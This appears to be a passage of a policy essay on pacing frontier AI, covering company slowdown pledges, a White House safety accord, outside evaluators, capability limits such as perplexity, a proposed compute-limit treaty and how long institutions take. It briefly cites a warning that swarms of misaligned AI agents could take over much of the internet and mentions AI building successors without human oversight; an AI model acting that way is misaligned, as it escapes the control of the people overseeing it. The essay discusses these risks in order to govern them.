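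The distinction between owning a place and owning what comes out of it makes some sense on the Moon but little on a small asteroid, because a company that mined the whole asteroid would own all of it without having claimed it. The same would be true of a civilization that captured all of a star's light. A treaty on distant resources would therefore have to limit how much anyone may use, as well as what they may claim.

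The ban on national claims has nevertheless held for almost 60 years. Countries have had to give up very little to keep it, but the way it began is encouraging. In 1966 neither superpower knew which of them would reach the Moon first, whereas everyone who negotiated over the seabed knew whose companies had the technology. The contrast supports agreeing early on claims to other star systems, while it is still uncertain who will reach them first.

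### Companies that promise to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a plan for slowing AI progress. The first step is to let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, with government help where the law makes this difficult, and democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He argued that spending an extra year or two on safety could greatly reduce the danger.

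Altman agreed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also asked the US government to support an international slowdown, according to Landemore and Tang. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, the evaluators, because the other steps depend on rivals and governments.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company might want a slowdown that preserved its lead. Altman's agreement counts somewhat against that explanation, since his company was falling behind, but he could also have wanted time to catch up. Neither company's motives matter much if someone else can enforce the limit.

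At the end of September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on safety. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company that broke it would risk its reputation but not a fine.

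Outside evaluators have begun to get access to AI companies, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can still hide. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but it leaves a rival company or the Chinese government with little more than METR's word.

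The companies also need to agree on what to limit. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better models score lower. Companies could promise not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

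A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

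Anthropic's chief scientist answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity is measured after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and write code. A company could stop the first stage just short of the limit and put all its effort into the second, which would make the model far more capable without changing its official score.

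In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI may build its own successors. He rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### Governments without AI companies

Other governments have asked for more. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for humanity to keep control of the most advanced AI models. Their call had 22 signatories from 20 countries at its release, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), and sought binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

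Countries without leading AI companies can still influence those companies by restricting access to their markets. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, urges every country to license developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Norway can't inspect a data centre in Texas, but it can stop Norwegians from buying the AI services that run there. If enough countries did this together, it might work like the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties. It would have less effect on a company that used its best model only for private research, because the company wouldn't be selling access to that model.

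### A treaty with penalties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rely on governments' power instead of companies' promises. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

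The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than some 2025 models needed. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are advanced Nvidia chips, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the banned level but only about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval, so small groups could do some unapproved training unnoticed.

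Better methods would also let people do more with the same number of operations. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve as much in four years as one 81 times as large does today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research. Such a ban is harder to check than a limit on large data centres, because research can take only a computer and an idea rather than thousands of expensive chips.

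Countries that stayed out could face economic sanctions. These might persuade a small country, but nobody could easily impose them on the United States or China, so the two would have to watch each other. They would also be the only members, at first, of the council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues defend this by saying that it reflects who has power and that fewer decision-makers could change the rules faster. Most of humanity would have no say in the halt, although governments could later lift it.

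Scher and colleagues concede that there isn't yet the political will for such a treaty. Their proposal has one advantage over the Baruch Plan, because neither side has superintelligence yet and both would give up the same thing. The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to give up a weapon it was close to building while the United States already had one.

### How long institutions take

Even a government willing to obey needs time. The table shows how long some institutions took and how much change would happen in that time if progress were ten times as fast as usual.

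| Process | Time taken | Change at ten times the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's proposed AGI convention | 1 month | 10 months |
| Iceland's Constitutional Council, drafting only | 4 months | 3 years |
| World citizens' assembly on food and climate | 6 months | 5 years |
| Outer Space Treaty, from first drafts to entry into force | 16 months | 13 years |
| Intelsat's permanent terms, from first talks to entry into force | 4 years | 40 years |
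| Kyoto's second set of targets, from agreement to entry into force | 8 years | 80 years |
| Law of the Sea, from first conference session to entry into force | 21 years | 210 years |
| Nuclear waste sites in Canada, Finland and Sweden, from search to agreement | 14–30 years | 140–300 years |

The 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning end between March and September 2027. Only the first three processes could finish by March, and two of those produced texts that no government had to follow. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters who expected AI to automate AI research between 2028 and 2033, but Amodei thinks this automation has already started.

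The slow cases were slow for different reasons. Siting took decades partly because engineers had to study the rock, while Kyoto's second targets took eight years to take effect mainly because governments were slow to ratify them. The two superpowers finished the Outer Space Treaty in 16 months because both wanted it. The conference that adopted the UN Charter took only two months, but American officials had been planning for six years.

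A one-month convention would likewise depend on work done beforehand. Governments would need to know where the large collections of chips are, because delegates could not wait two years after agreeing to a limit to learn what it applied to. They would also need evaluators already inside the companies who could report to all the parties. The panel that decides when to call the convention would need members and access to data, and someone would need legal authority to order a pause the same day. If delegates wanted advice from a citizens' assembly, its members would have to be trained and ready to meet.

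They would also need a rule for what happens if the month ends without agreement. If development resumed, the country in the lead could get what it wanted by stalling. If the pause continued, that country would have a reason to bargain, but it would be less likely to agree to the convention in the first place. It might accept a narrower rule that kept only the most dangerous steps on hold, such as letting AI build its successors without human oversight. Slower institutions could decide later who owns star systems and what political rights digital minds have, as long as nobody could settle those questions by force in the meantime.

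### Does legitimacy or power produce compliance?

One view is that governments and companies obey institutions they consider legitimate, so a fair process would produce most of the compliance it needed. The opposing view is that they obey when someone can force them to, or when obeying suits them anyway. High rates of compliance don't show which view is right. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly keep their treaties because they sign ones that require little of them. The Paris Agreement fits this pattern, since it lets each country set its own emissions target.

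Studies of who joins treaties support the same conclusion. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments usually followed it. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that most of them had already been inclined to do so, and that the commitment itself had much less effect than it seemed to.

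Legitimacy may still make the difference in a close case. Suppose a country would gain 10 by breaking an agreement and faces a 30% chance of a penalty worth 20. The expected penalty is 6, so the country breaks the agreement. If other countries thought the agreement fair and resented the breach, the country might also lose 5 in trade and cooperation. Its expected loss would then be 11, and it would do better to comply. But if breaking the agreement would win it control of superintelligence, which it valued at 1,000, these losses would not deter it.

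In this example, legitimacy works by persuading other people to use their power. The 1,300 employees who want a slowdown have influence because their companies need them. If AI did their jobs, their opinion of a company's conduct would affect the company much less. A legitimate institution would therefore be most useful while the powerful still depend on other people.

To separate the two views, researchers need cases where actors lose by obeying and nobody can punish disobedience. Deep-sea mining may soon provide one. Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* predicts disputes between states and with companies, and advises investors to assess the risks carefully. If The Metals Company gets its permit, researchers could see whether refiners and banks in other countries turn down cheap metal because the International Seabed Authority never approved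 it. Such refusals would be most informative in countries that have no mines of their own to protect and no law against buying the metal.

AI companies could provide another test. Suppose a company has promised to follow its evaluators' advice, and they advise it to delay a model. A rival releases a similar model, and no regulator can make either company wait. If the first company still held its model back for six months and lost customers, its promise would have had some effect without anyone enforcing it.
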